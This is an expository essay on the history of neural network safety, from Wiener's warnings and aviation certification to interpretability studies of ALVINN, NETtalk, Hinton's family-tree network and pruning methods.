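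Samuel's argument is a good reply to anyone who fears that machines will come to have a will, but it is weaker against Wiener's argument, which doesn't depend on machines having one. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. To answer Wiener, Samuel has to assume that people can foresee what a machine will do because they gave it its instructions. Turing had already called this kind of assumption a fallacy. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to it, because they assume that when a mind learns a fact, it also learns all the consequences. Wiener reported that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, which would not have happened if the programmers could foresee the programs' moves.

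At other times, Wiener and Samuel were closer in their views. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes Wiener's 1950 statement that machines are "helpless by themselves" and dangerous in the hands of people who use them to control others. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, agreed with its statement that the dangers of machines embody human stupidity and shortcomings. But he still described Wiener's 1960 essay as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought events had proved the fears largely unjustified. That judgment was early, since hardly any learning machines yet controlled anything outside a laboratory.

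### Tracing code to requirements

When nobody can intervene in time, engineers have to find faults beforehand. Aviation has a strict procedure for this, set out in DO-178B, but learned networks do not fit it. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart published this standard for airborne software in 1992. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

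Developers who follow DO-178B first write down what the software must do, then refine these high-level requirements into low-level ones, and then write the code. Reviewers check that every requirement has code that carries it out, and that every piece of code has a requirement that explains why it is there. For example, if a warning is required to sound when the aircraft is below 800 feet with its landing gear up, the code will contain a comparison with the number 800, which a reviewer can match to the requirement. A network trained to give the same warning might contain the weight −6.4, which doesn't correspond to anything in the requirements.

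An inspector approves critical software when its parts trace to requirements. Because the individual weights of a trained network do not trace to requirements, the inspector cannot approve the network this way. This matters more for autonomous systems, because software that acts without a pilot's approval is more likely to need one of the upper certification levels.

DO-178B also has developers check how much of the code their tests have exercised, but a network can pass this check with too little testing. A program could run the hand-built exclusive-or network with a single line of code, which adds up a unit's weighted inputs and compares the total with its threshold. The input (1,0) runs this line three times. The total exceeds the threshold for h1 and for the output unit but not for h2, so one test has exercised the line and both outcomes of the comparison. If the weight from h2 to the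 output is changed from −1 to 0, the same test gives the same correct answer and the same coverage, although the network now gets (1,1) wrong. Covering the branches of a conventional program is informative because they contain much of its logic, whereas a network's logic is in its weights and thresholds.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's standard for the worst failures, which is usually about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for T hours without failing, and its failures would come at random at a constant rate, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/T. Showing that it is below one in a billion therefore takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. DO-178B assigns no failure rates to software and relies on disciplined development instead. Tracing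 is only a means to safety, and engineers trust a turbine blade without tracing its crystals to a requirement because they have tested blades like it. But because testing cannot reach the standard for the worst failures, someone who gives up tracing there needs another substitute, such as a proof about the network's behaviour, a simpler backup system that takes over, or a new kind of discipline.

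European regulators have mainly chosen the new discipline, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls "learning assurance" in guidance whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers set requirements for the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance on new data, and then show that they have met them. This restores a chain of evidence, but for the network as a whole rather than for each of its parts. The agency also asks for explanations suited to the people who develop, operate and investigate the system. Its guidance covers machines that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, and the consultation ran into February 2026.

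The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that separates "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed once in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It recommends proceeding in small steps, starting where the risk is low. At the start of 2026, aviation had guidance, a roadmap and a draft, but no settled general route for a network to take over a Level A task on its own.

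### Who answers for the machine

When a learning machine causes an accident, people want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be no fair answer. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. If the machine keeps learning after delivery, neither its makers nor its operator can predict or control what it does, and the machine itself cannot be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept a gap in responsibility that its traditional concepts cannot close.

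Opacity and continued learning cause separate problems for a machine's makers. Opacity leaves them without knowledge of what the machine has learned, because they cannot simply look it up in the weights. They also lack control if the machine keeps learning after delivery, since the machine in an accident is then no longer the one they tested. Freezing the weights before delivery largely removes this second problem, because the makers can test the exact version that customers will use and can be at fault for testing it badly.

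Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap opens depends more on human choices than on the technology. People decide whether to release a machine they cannot predict, and they can settle beforehand who will answer for it. Many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner did not expect it. Similarly, a maker can often foresee that there will be accidents without foreseeing any particular one, and that may be enough to hold the maker responsible.

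Johnson seems right about liability, since a legislature can require payment without finding anyone at fault. Blame is harder to assign by law. If a company took every reasonable precaution and its machine still did something nobody could have expected, making the company pay does not show that it did wrong. The same is true of a surgeon whose careful operation fails, yet few people would call surgery a threat to our concepts of responsibility. Matthias did find a real problem for makers who release a machine when they cannot tell whether they have been careful enough. They cannot use its opacity as an excuse. The data scientist Ellie Dobson told Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) that the Bank of England could not say "the black box made me do it" if setting interest rates went wrong.

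### The autonomy of the person affected

In ethics, autonomy usually means a person's control over their own life, and an opaque decision can reduce that control even if an official approves it. The standard example is credit, where US law has required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Telling applicants that their credit score was too low is not enough. The machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani told Scientific American that a deep network might be unable to supply such reasons.

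Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a right to reasons on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules an institution uses to make decisions so that they can try to meet them and object when the institution applies them wrongly.

If a bank rejects an applicant because her debts are 40 per cent of her income, she needs to know that the debts counted against her and what level would have been acceptable. She does not need an account of every hidden unit. But the reason the bank gives must match what the network based its decision on. If the bank names her debts when the network responded to her postcode, she will pay off the debts for nothing and will not know that she should complain about the postcode.

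### Trusting brains

One objection to all these worries is that people already depend on their brains without understanding them. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that scientists should embrace deep learning without being too fussy about the black box, because each of them carries one around: "you trust your brain all the time". If that trust is reasonable, then people can reasonably trust something they do not understand.

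Baldi's supporters can add that people often give incomplete reasons for their decisions. In the same article, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat pointed out that a doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that good doctors need two decades to learn their work because no book contains everything they know. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964) had already relayed the observation that people who classify things often do not know what they base their classifications on.

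The reasons people give can also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Requiring networks to explain themselves as well as people do would therefore set a fairly low standard.

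Human brains are also opaque, but people don't trust someone to drive or fly just because they have one. Five-year-olds aren't allowed to drive, adults have to pass a test, and airline pilots have regular medical examinations and fly with a colleague. A driving test can take less than an hour because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, such as that someone who steers around a parked van will also steer around a parked lorry. A network that passes the same test might have relied on the colour of the van, and the examiner doesn't have a lifetime of experience with networks to rule this out.

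Hong quotes a similar objection from 1963 by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser wrote that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he called the intelligence of computers "inhuman" and said it does not grow and has no emotional basis. He thought this was harmless in technical work, where success is easy to define, but serious if people used computers to make social decisions.

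Machines that run copies of the same network can also all fail at once, which can make them less safe to leave unsupervised than a group of people who are equally opaque and equally reliable on average. Suppose an unusual light on the road has a one in a thousand chance of confusing each driver, independently of the others. If 1,000 drivers meet it, one will make a mistake on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in nine million. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same network, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the light causes the network to make an error. The average number of mistakes is still one, but if the network goes wrong, all 1,000 cars go wrong together.

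Baldi's comparison thus refutes the claim that nobody should ever rely on what they do not understand. It barely weakens Wiener's argument, because human supervisors think at about the same speed as the people they supervise. In one respect, the comparison also supports trying to open the black box, because anyone who has a network's weights can print them out and rerun the same situation with one connection changed, as often as they like, which nobody can do with a pilot's brain.

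## What faults did good test results hide, and how were they found?

Having a network's weights helps with safety only if someone can find faults in them that tests missed. Dean Pomerleau tried to do this around 1990, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, with his road-following network ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network).

### How ALVINN learned to drive

ALVINN's input is a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, so it has 960 input units. These connect to four hidden units (five in some versions), which connect to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights in the version with four hidden units. That total includes the biases, with 961 × 4 weights leading into the hidden units and 5 × 30 into the output units.

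If the target were a single output switched on and the rest off, a small shift of the road could require a completely different answer. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used a "hill" of target activations instead:

x_i = e^(−d_i²/10),

where d_i is the distance, in units, from output i to the correct steering direction. If that direction falls halfway between two outputs, both have a target of 0.98, and the targets further out on each side are 0.80, 0.54, 0.29 and so on. A slight shift of the road then moves the hill slightly. The vehicle steers towards the middle of the hill that the network produces.

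Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes an early version of the driving network that learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. On new simulated scenes, it came within two output units of the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. But it often drove poorly when real roads differed from the simulated ones, so Pomerleau began to train networks while a person drove, with the camera image as the input and the driver's steering as the target.

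This created two problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data has no examples of recovering from a mistake. A long straight stretch can also make the network forget what it has learned about curves. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved the first problem by shifting and rotating each image to make 14 more. These showed the road as it would look from a vehicle out of position, and he corrected the steering target for each one. For the second, he trained on a varied store of 200 images and replaced only 15 at a time. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles an hour, the network could take over.

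*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's doctoral thesis (1992), reports that a neural network drove a vehicle almost as accurately as the person who had trained it. The vehicle dripped water along its path so that Pomerleau could measure how far it strayed from the centre of a narrow paved road. Over three runs of 140 metres, the network was an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre, compared with 5.7 centimetres for the person.

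### The swerve at the bridge

Pomerleau's best-known failure happened on a wider road. He described it to a Nature reporter 25 years later, and that account differs somewhat from the one in his thesis.

| Detail | Recollection in 2016 | Thesis of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | City streets | A four-lane divided highway |
| Vehicle | A Humvee | Navlab II, for highway driving |
| Event | The vehicle swerved at a bridge and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel | The vehicle swerved at a bridge with barriers along its edge and the safety driver intervened |
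| Cause | The network used grassy roadsides as a guide | The network relied on the edges of the image, where there had been grass |
| Evidence for the cause | The network's responses to various visual stimuli | A diagram of its weights, and its errors on images with a guardrail |

The two accounts agree on the swerve, the bridge and the grass. They are also consistent about the vehicle, because Carnegie Mellon built Navlab II on a Humvee. The thesis is the better source on the type of road because Pomerleau wrote it much closer to the event.

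The thesis also explains why the network relied on the grass. It had trained on less than two miles of highway, with grass all along the left side. Pomerleau's preprocessing made blue things bright and green things dark, so the grass appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle became and the more the vehicle needed to turn right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to steering until the vehicle reached a bridge, where a barrier replaced the grass.

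Pomerleau supports this explanation with the network's weights, which were large for pixels in the upper corners and small for much of the road. He also tested the network on 180 highway images, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left. Its average steering error on those 32 was more than twice its average on the full set. The full set includes the guardrail images, so the gap between them and the other images was even larger.

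Before the bridge, this network had driven about four miles without help. Pomerleau calls even that distance "somewhat fortuitous", since the stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. The vehicle had often swerved slightly towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were against the background. This was some warning, but the safety driver let the run continue because the swerves were small.

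Training on a longer stretch of road might not have fixed the fault. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training images show grass and 10 show a bridge. If using the grass lowers the error by 0.02 on each ordinary image and raises it by 1 on each bridge image, the total error still falls by 9.8. Backpropagation would therefore train the network to use the grass, even though the training images included bridges.

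The same thing happened on a dirt road with a ditch on its right. Pomerleau reports that the network drove well in the direction it had trained in, but the fault showed when it came back the other way and swerved from side to side. He then looked for the cause in its hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road and a strong dependence on the ditch, which was now on the left.

### What the hidden units detected

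The first chapter of the thesis claims that neural networks "are not just black boxes" and that people can analyse and understand their internal representations. Chapter 6 argues for this, starting with weight diagrams.

A weight diagram shows the 960 weights into a hidden unit, laid out like the camera image, with white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones. A strip above them shows the unit's weights to the 30 steering outputs. In a network trained on single-lane roads of a fixed width, one hidden unit had positive weights from a road-shaped area on the left of the image and positive weights to the sharp-left outputs. It detected a road on the left and steered the vehicle back towards it.

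That description is incomplete. Some weights from the middle of the road-shaped area were negative, so the unit responded more to the road's edges than to its surface. The unit also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre. Another unit in a network of this kind detected roads in two positions and supported a slight turn either way.

Training on roads of varying width produced different detectors. One unit responded to the left edge of the road and supported a wide range of steering directions, because the position of one edge does not show where the middle of the road is. Other units had to detect the right edge. On highways, the networks learned to detect painted lines, which, like the road edges, nobody had programmed them to look for. Pomerleau also found this on a two-lane highway, where the diagrams show detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line on the right.

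Weight diagrams have limits even for a network this small. The edge detector also had large weights from the far right column of the image, which Pomerleau could not explain. Other units had no obvious interpretation, and a diagram of one unit does not show how it works with the rest. He therefore developed *sensitivity analysis*, which measures what a hidden unit contributes to the right answer:

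1. Show the network images with the road at many positions and angles, and record the hidden unit's activation for each.
2. For each image, look up the weight from the hidden unit to the output that represents the correct steering direction.
3. Multiply the activation by the weight.

Suppose that a road on the left gives the unit an activation of 0.8, and that its weight to the correct output is 1.5. The contribution is 1.2, which helps to turn that output on. If a straight road gives an activation of −0.5 and the weight to the straight-ahead output is −1, the contribution is 0.5. The unit therefore helps in this case too, although its activation is negative. (These numbers are invented, but Pomerleau found this pattern in a unit that at first sight seemed only to favour left turns.)

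To analyse a whole network, he added up the contributions of its four hidden units. In one network, units 1 and 3 turned on the correct output, while units 2 and 4 worked against it for almost every road position. This was odd, because training should have removed weights that only did harm. He then repeated the calculation for a wrong output, 15 places away from the correct one, and found that units 2 and 4 were crucial for keeping that output off. A record of when unit 2 was active would not have revealed this by itself, because the unit was active for a wide range of roads.

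Sensitivity analysis could also reveal faults that were hard to see in the weights. Pomerleau trained one network on a road with no left turns, without adding shifted and rotated images. Its weight diagram looked unremarkable, but the analysis showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn. But Pomerleau had created this gap in the training himself, so he knew which fault to expect.

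The method needs a person to choose what to vary. Pomerleau varied the position and angle of the road, and an analyst who did only this on images with grassy roadsides could miss a network's reliance on the grass. To expose that fault, the analyst would have to think of removing the grass. The weight diagram was more useful here because it showed which parts of the image mattered without anyone having to suspect them first. The thesis therefore supports its claim about black boxes well for networks with four or five hidden units and weights that form a picture. It gives much less reason to expect the same success with larger networks or with inputs that people cannot view as an image.

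### Training with false guardrails

Once Pomerleau knew that the network depended on the roadside, he tried to make it ignore the roadside by adding random noise to every pixel. The noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass, so the networks relied on the grass even more.

He then added *structured noise*, which imitates objects such as guardrails and passing cars. On three out of four presentations of an image, his program chose a starting pixel, usually near one of the upper corners. If the pixel belonged to an existing feature of a suitable size, the program changed that feature's brightness. Otherwise it drew a new feature around the pixel. For the shape, it picked a hidden unit h and included each pixel i for which

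α|w_ih − w_sh| + (1 − α)‖i − s‖

was below a threshold. Here s is the starting pixel, w_ih and w_sh are the weights from the two pixels to the hidden unit, and ‖i − s‖ is the distance between the pixels. The first term makes the new feature follow the pattern of the network's own weights, and the second keeps it compact. With α between 0.1 and 0.3, the results looked realistic and disturbed the hidden units strongly, which taught the network not to depend on whatever was in those places.

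The large weights in the upper corners disappeared, and the network relied mainly on the line at the left edge of its lane. Its steering error on the guardrail images no longer differed significantly from its error on the whole test set. On the highway where the earlier network had failed after four miles, the new one crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help, at an average of 45 miles an hour. Fourteen cars passed it without disrupting its driving.

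This is better evidence for the explanation than the weight diagram alone, because Pomerleau changed the suspected cause and the failure went away. The distances are less conclusive, since 21.2 miles was the new network's best run and two others ended after just over 10. The best run ended when the network failed to handle a change in the road's width. The noise also imitated only some of the unexpected things that can appear in an image. It mostly disturbed the edges, and Pomerleau acknowledges that a car directly ahead can hide the middle.

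### Estimating when the network is wrong

A network that cannot handle every surprise would be safer if it gave a warning. Pomerleau first measured how far the output differed from the nearest ideal hill. At a fork, for example, the network produced two hills, one for each road. Over many trials, this difference had an average correlation of 0.82 with the steering error. (A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no such relation.)

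But a network can produce a perfect hill for an image unlike any it has seen. When Pomerleau erased part of the right lane marking from a simulated road, the network's output moved slightly closer to the ideal. Steering straight ahead was reasonable, but the gap could also have been an exit that the vehicle was supposed to take.

His second method checked the input instead. He gave the network additional outputs, one for each pixel, and trained it to reproduce the camera image as well as steer. Four hidden units cannot store every possible image, so they learn to represent the ones that are common in training. When the input showed the road with the gap, the network produced an image of a road with an unbroken line, and subtracting one image from the other showed where the gap was.

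He had tried two simpler ways of reconstructing the input, including network inversion, but both could blend different roads into one picture if those roads required the same steering. The version with additional outputs avoided this. On a 500-metre stretch of road, the correlation with steering error was 0.92 for this version's reconstruction error, 0.90 for the shape of the output hill, and 0.76 for one of the simpler reconstructions.

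These correlations are high, but the stretch included intersections and a change from one lane to two, where both kinds of error rose sharply. A few large peaks can produce a high correlation even if the method is poor at distinguishing small errors. The steering error was also only the difference between the network's steering and a human driver's. Unfamiliar images are not always dangerous, either. An earlier version of the reconstruction method gave a higher error estimate on an unusually sharp bend that the network steered correctly. Pomerleau suggested combining the two methods, because checking the output hill can miss a strange image and checking the reconstruction can give a false alarm on a harmless one. Either method can give a warning while the vehicle is moving, as Wiener's argument requires.

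### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Any test with enough bridges would have revealed ALVINN's reliance on grass. Around the same time, a medical project ran into a fault that more test cases from the same hospitals could not reveal. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods in *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (1997). They built the models with data from 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Rich Caruana and colleagues later described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

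Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models were trained on data about who had asthma and who died, so they predicted what happened to patients under the care they had received.

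Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary patients die, and 5 per cent of patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 20 per cent would die without it. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk for patients with asthma matches the records. But if a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a risk below 6 per cent, patients with asthma lose intensive care and their risk rises to 20 per cent. The 5 per cent prediction would still count as correct in a test on further records from the same hospitals, because the patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

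The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The size of the advantage depended on the data and the measure. When Cooper and colleagues used each of the eight models to pick out the patients most likely to survive, the error rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

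The project chose logistic regression for use with patients despite the network's higher AUC. The network had trained on the same data as the rules, so it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma. Its developers could have tried to correct that pattern, but they were more worried about similar ones that no readable model had exposed. For example, the network might have predicted a low risk for pregnant women if they too had received especially intensive care.

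This was a reason to distrust the network, but it did not show what the network had learned. A researcher could have tested for the suspected fault by changing only the asthma input for many patients and watching the predicted risk. That test could still miss an effect the network had learned from related inputs, such as other lung conditions.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each effect as a graph. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could remove that effect without retraining the whole model. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. On these data, at least, using a readable model did not mean giving up accuracy. The graphs made the asthma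 pattern visible, but someone still had to know enough medicine to see that it was dangerous.

### The network that learned the weather

A more famous story of a hidden fault has much weaker evidence behind it. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network does well on photographs held back for testing but fails in the field. Someone notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

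In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes his search for the source of the tank story. He found versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s, but no report of the experiment itself. The versions contradict one another on details such as whether the network learned to detect the weather or the time of day. He concluded that the events probably never happened. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs during the 1960s. Branwen thinks the story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether a difference between the photographs might explain the results.

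## What did researchers find when they examined hidden units and inputs?

ALVINN's weights formed a picture, but few networks have weights that do. Other researchers looked for meaning in hidden units by grouping their activations, tracing their effect on the output or removing units. Some studied the inputs to find which mattered most or which would produce a chosen answer.

### Two family trees in six hidden units

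In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) taught a network the relationships in two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they contain 104 facts, one of which is that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer. Given a person and a relationship, the network has to name everyone who fits, such as both of Colin's aunts.

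The input has a separate unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships. This encoding doesn't mark nationality or age, so any two people look equally similar. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 units, which leads to a layer of 6 and then to 24 outputs, one per person.

Weights are unusually informative in this design because only one person's input unit is on at a time. The total input to one of the first six hidden units is therefore a single weight plus the bias, so the unit's 24 weights show how it responds to each person in the two families. In ALVINN, by contrast, each pixel's effect was added to that of 959 others.

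Hinton found that unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2's activation varied with generation and was intermediate for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar codes. On new questions, the network also slightly activated the counterpart of the right answer.

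None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which at first seemed surprising. Hinton reasoned that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. He expected that adding a term like "spouse" would lead the network to encode the first person's sex as well. His explanation is more useful than a label because adding such a term would test it.

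The evidence that the network had learned general features was encouraging but limited. Hinton twice trained it on 100 of the facts, from different random starting weights, and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the perfect result in their shorter paper of the same year. Both papers name the roles of only three of the six person units. Someone who already has a family tree in mind will easily recognise "generation" in a set of weights, but may not recognise a useful grouping that has no name.

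Hinton had also made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Without this *weight decay*, the network needed 573 sweeps through the examples to reach a negligible error; he ran the version with weight decay for 1,500. He noted that weight decay sometimes led two units to develop nearly the same weights, each half as large as one unit would need, because two half-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one full-sized weight.

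### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Interpreting single units worked less well in NETtalk, a network that turned English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, showed the network seven letters at a time and trained it to give the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, with 18,629 weights and thresholds. They analysed a version that had learned the 1,000 most common English words to 95 per cent accuracy.

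About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared patterns across the whole hidden layer. For each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as the letter "c" pronounced as /k/, they averaged each hidden unit's activation, which produced 79 lists of 80 numbers, one per hidden unit.

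They then applied *hierarchical clustering*, which repeatedly joins the two most similar lists or groups of lists until everything is in one tree. For example, with two units, two vowels might have average activations of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and two consonants (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.7). The vowels are 0.14 apart and the consonants 0.22, so the method joins the vowels first and then the consonants. It measures the distance between two groups by their two most distant members, here 1.13 apart, so the vowels and consonants join last.

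In NETtalk, too, the top of the tree separated all vowels from all consonants. The vowels then split by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starts. They found completely different weights and could not match units in one network to units in another, but the trees were the same except for some details.

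Clustering can find this agreement because the distance between two lists is a sum over all the units, so reordering the units does not change it. But clustering produces a tree from any data, and the tree shows only which inputs produce similar hidden activity, not how the later weights use that similarity. Some of the division between vowels and consonants also came from the task, because the network had to produce different outputs for the two groups. The output code described most vowels by features such as tongue height, and most consonants by features such as voicing and where the mouth closes.

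But the network had done more than memorise its vocabulary. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 words, got 77 per cent of the sounds right on a 20,012-word dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network stored about 80,000 bits of information, while the dictionary needed nearly 2,000,000.

### What a unit contributes

A strongly active unit has little effect on an output if the weight between them is tiny, and a large weight has little effect if the unit is nearly off. Dennis Sanger's *contribution analysis* (1989) therefore multiplies the two. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give the definition as

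contribution = activation of the unit × its weight to the output × sign of the target,

where the sign is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the right answer. With a target of "on", a weight of 5 and an activation of 0.02 contribute 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.9 contribute 0.45. Pomerleau's sensitivity analysis of ALVINN used almost the same product.

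Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output, hidden unit and input pattern, then took slices of this block of numbers. A slice for one output shows which hidden units contribute to it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it affects. He summarised each slice using *principal components analysis*, a way to find a few weighted sums that capture most of the variation in a large table.

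Shultz and Elman extended this to networks in which some connections skip the hidden layers, so hidden activations alone don't show everything the network does. In one test, three networks had to add two numbers and compare the sum with a third. The hidden units mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". They were not needed for the addition, because every unit adds up its inputs.

Shultz and Elman also trained three networks to tell apart two interlocking spirals, using 194 points. Each point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, across the centre. The contributions for the two points were similar, and the main components picked out an hourglass-shaped region, turned to a different angle in each network. This similarity showed that the networks used the symmetry of the problem, but it hid how they told the two points apart. Shultz and Elman traced the difficulty to the sign of the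 target, which flips the contributions for one spiral. They noted that a network does not have access to the target when it computes its answer, so there is a case for leaving the sign out.

A unit's contribution also does not measure how much the output would change without the unit. If a unit contributes 3 to a logistic output whose target is "on", removing it lowers the output from 0.99995 to 0.9991 when the total input is 10, but from 0.73 to 0.12 when the total input is 1.

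### Removing units and weights

The direct test is to remove a part and see how much worse the network becomes. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky called their 1989 version *skeletonization*. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Removing every unit in turn takes a long time, so they estimated relevance by giving each unit an imaginary dial α, which multiplies its activation and normally stands at 1. The estimate is

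ρ = −∂E/∂α, evaluated at α = 1,

where E is the error. It says how fast the error would rise if someone started to turn the unit down, and backpropagation can compute it for all units in one pass.

In one of their tests, the network's output had to turn on when inputs A and B were both on, regardless of C and D, and also when all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, one learned the rule and the other learned the exception. The network would get four of the 16 input combinations wrong without the rule unit, but only one wrong without the exception unit, and the rule unit received a much higher relevance score. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that follows a single readable rule and is right for 15 of the 16 combinations.

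This method is good for finding out what a network does most of the time but poor for finding rare faults, because relevance depends on how often each case occurs in the data. If ALVINN had had a unit that mattered only at bridges, and its test images had included few bridges, the method would have marked that unit as dispensable.

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla applied the idea to single weights in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). Changing each weight u_k by a small amount δu_k changes the error by approximately

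δE = Σ g_k δu_k + ½ Σ h_kk δu_k² + ½ Σ h_jk δu_j δu_k,

where the last sum covers pairs of different weights. Here g_k is the slope of the error with respect to a weight and the h terms are its second derivatives, or curvatures. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum disappears. LeCun and colleagues also ignored the last sum. Deleting a weight means changing it by −u_k, which leaves the *saliency*

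s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2.

A weight of 3 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.045, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 0.25. The smaller weight is therefore more important, and choosing which to delete by size alone would remove the wrong one. Researchers retrain the network after each round of deletions. On a network that read handwritten digits, LeCun and colleagues used the method as a guide to reduce the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of four. Automatic deletion then reduced the number by a further factor of more than two. The network became faster and slightly more accurate.

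The sum they ignored matters when two weights have the same effect, as in the duplicate units that Hinton's weight decay sometimes produced. Suppose an output is w1 + w2, the target is 2, both weights equal 1, and the error is half the squared difference. Each weight has a curvature of 1 and a saliency of 0.5, which suggests that deleting both would raise the error by 1, but it actually rises by 2. If only one weight is deleted and the network is retrained, the other grows to 2 and the error returns to zero. Each weight looks moderately important by itself, but the network needs only one of them.

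Pruning shows whether a network still performs well without a part, on particular data and with or without further training, but not what that part represents. It does make other methods easier to apply, since fewer parts remain to explain. Later evidence also suggests that the parts people can interpret are not especially important. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers and found that units that responded mainly to one class mattered no more to accuracy than units whose responses were hard to interpret.

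### Running a network backwards

In 1989 Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann used gradient descent to find inputs that produce a chosen output. Their method, *network inversion*, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. It starts from some input and uses the chain rule, as backpropagation does, to change the input values step by step until the output is close to the chosen one.

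Suppose a network has a single logistic unit, y = 1/(1 + e^(−(x1 + x2 − 1))), and we search for inputs that produce an output of 0.9. At the starting point (0, 0), the output is 0.27. The error changes with each input at a rate of (0.27 − 0.9) × 0.27 × 0.73, or about −0.124, so a step size of 1 raises both inputs by 0.124. The two inputs always rise by the same amount, so the search ends near (1.6, 1.6). If it starts from (2, 0), it ends near (2.6, 0.6).

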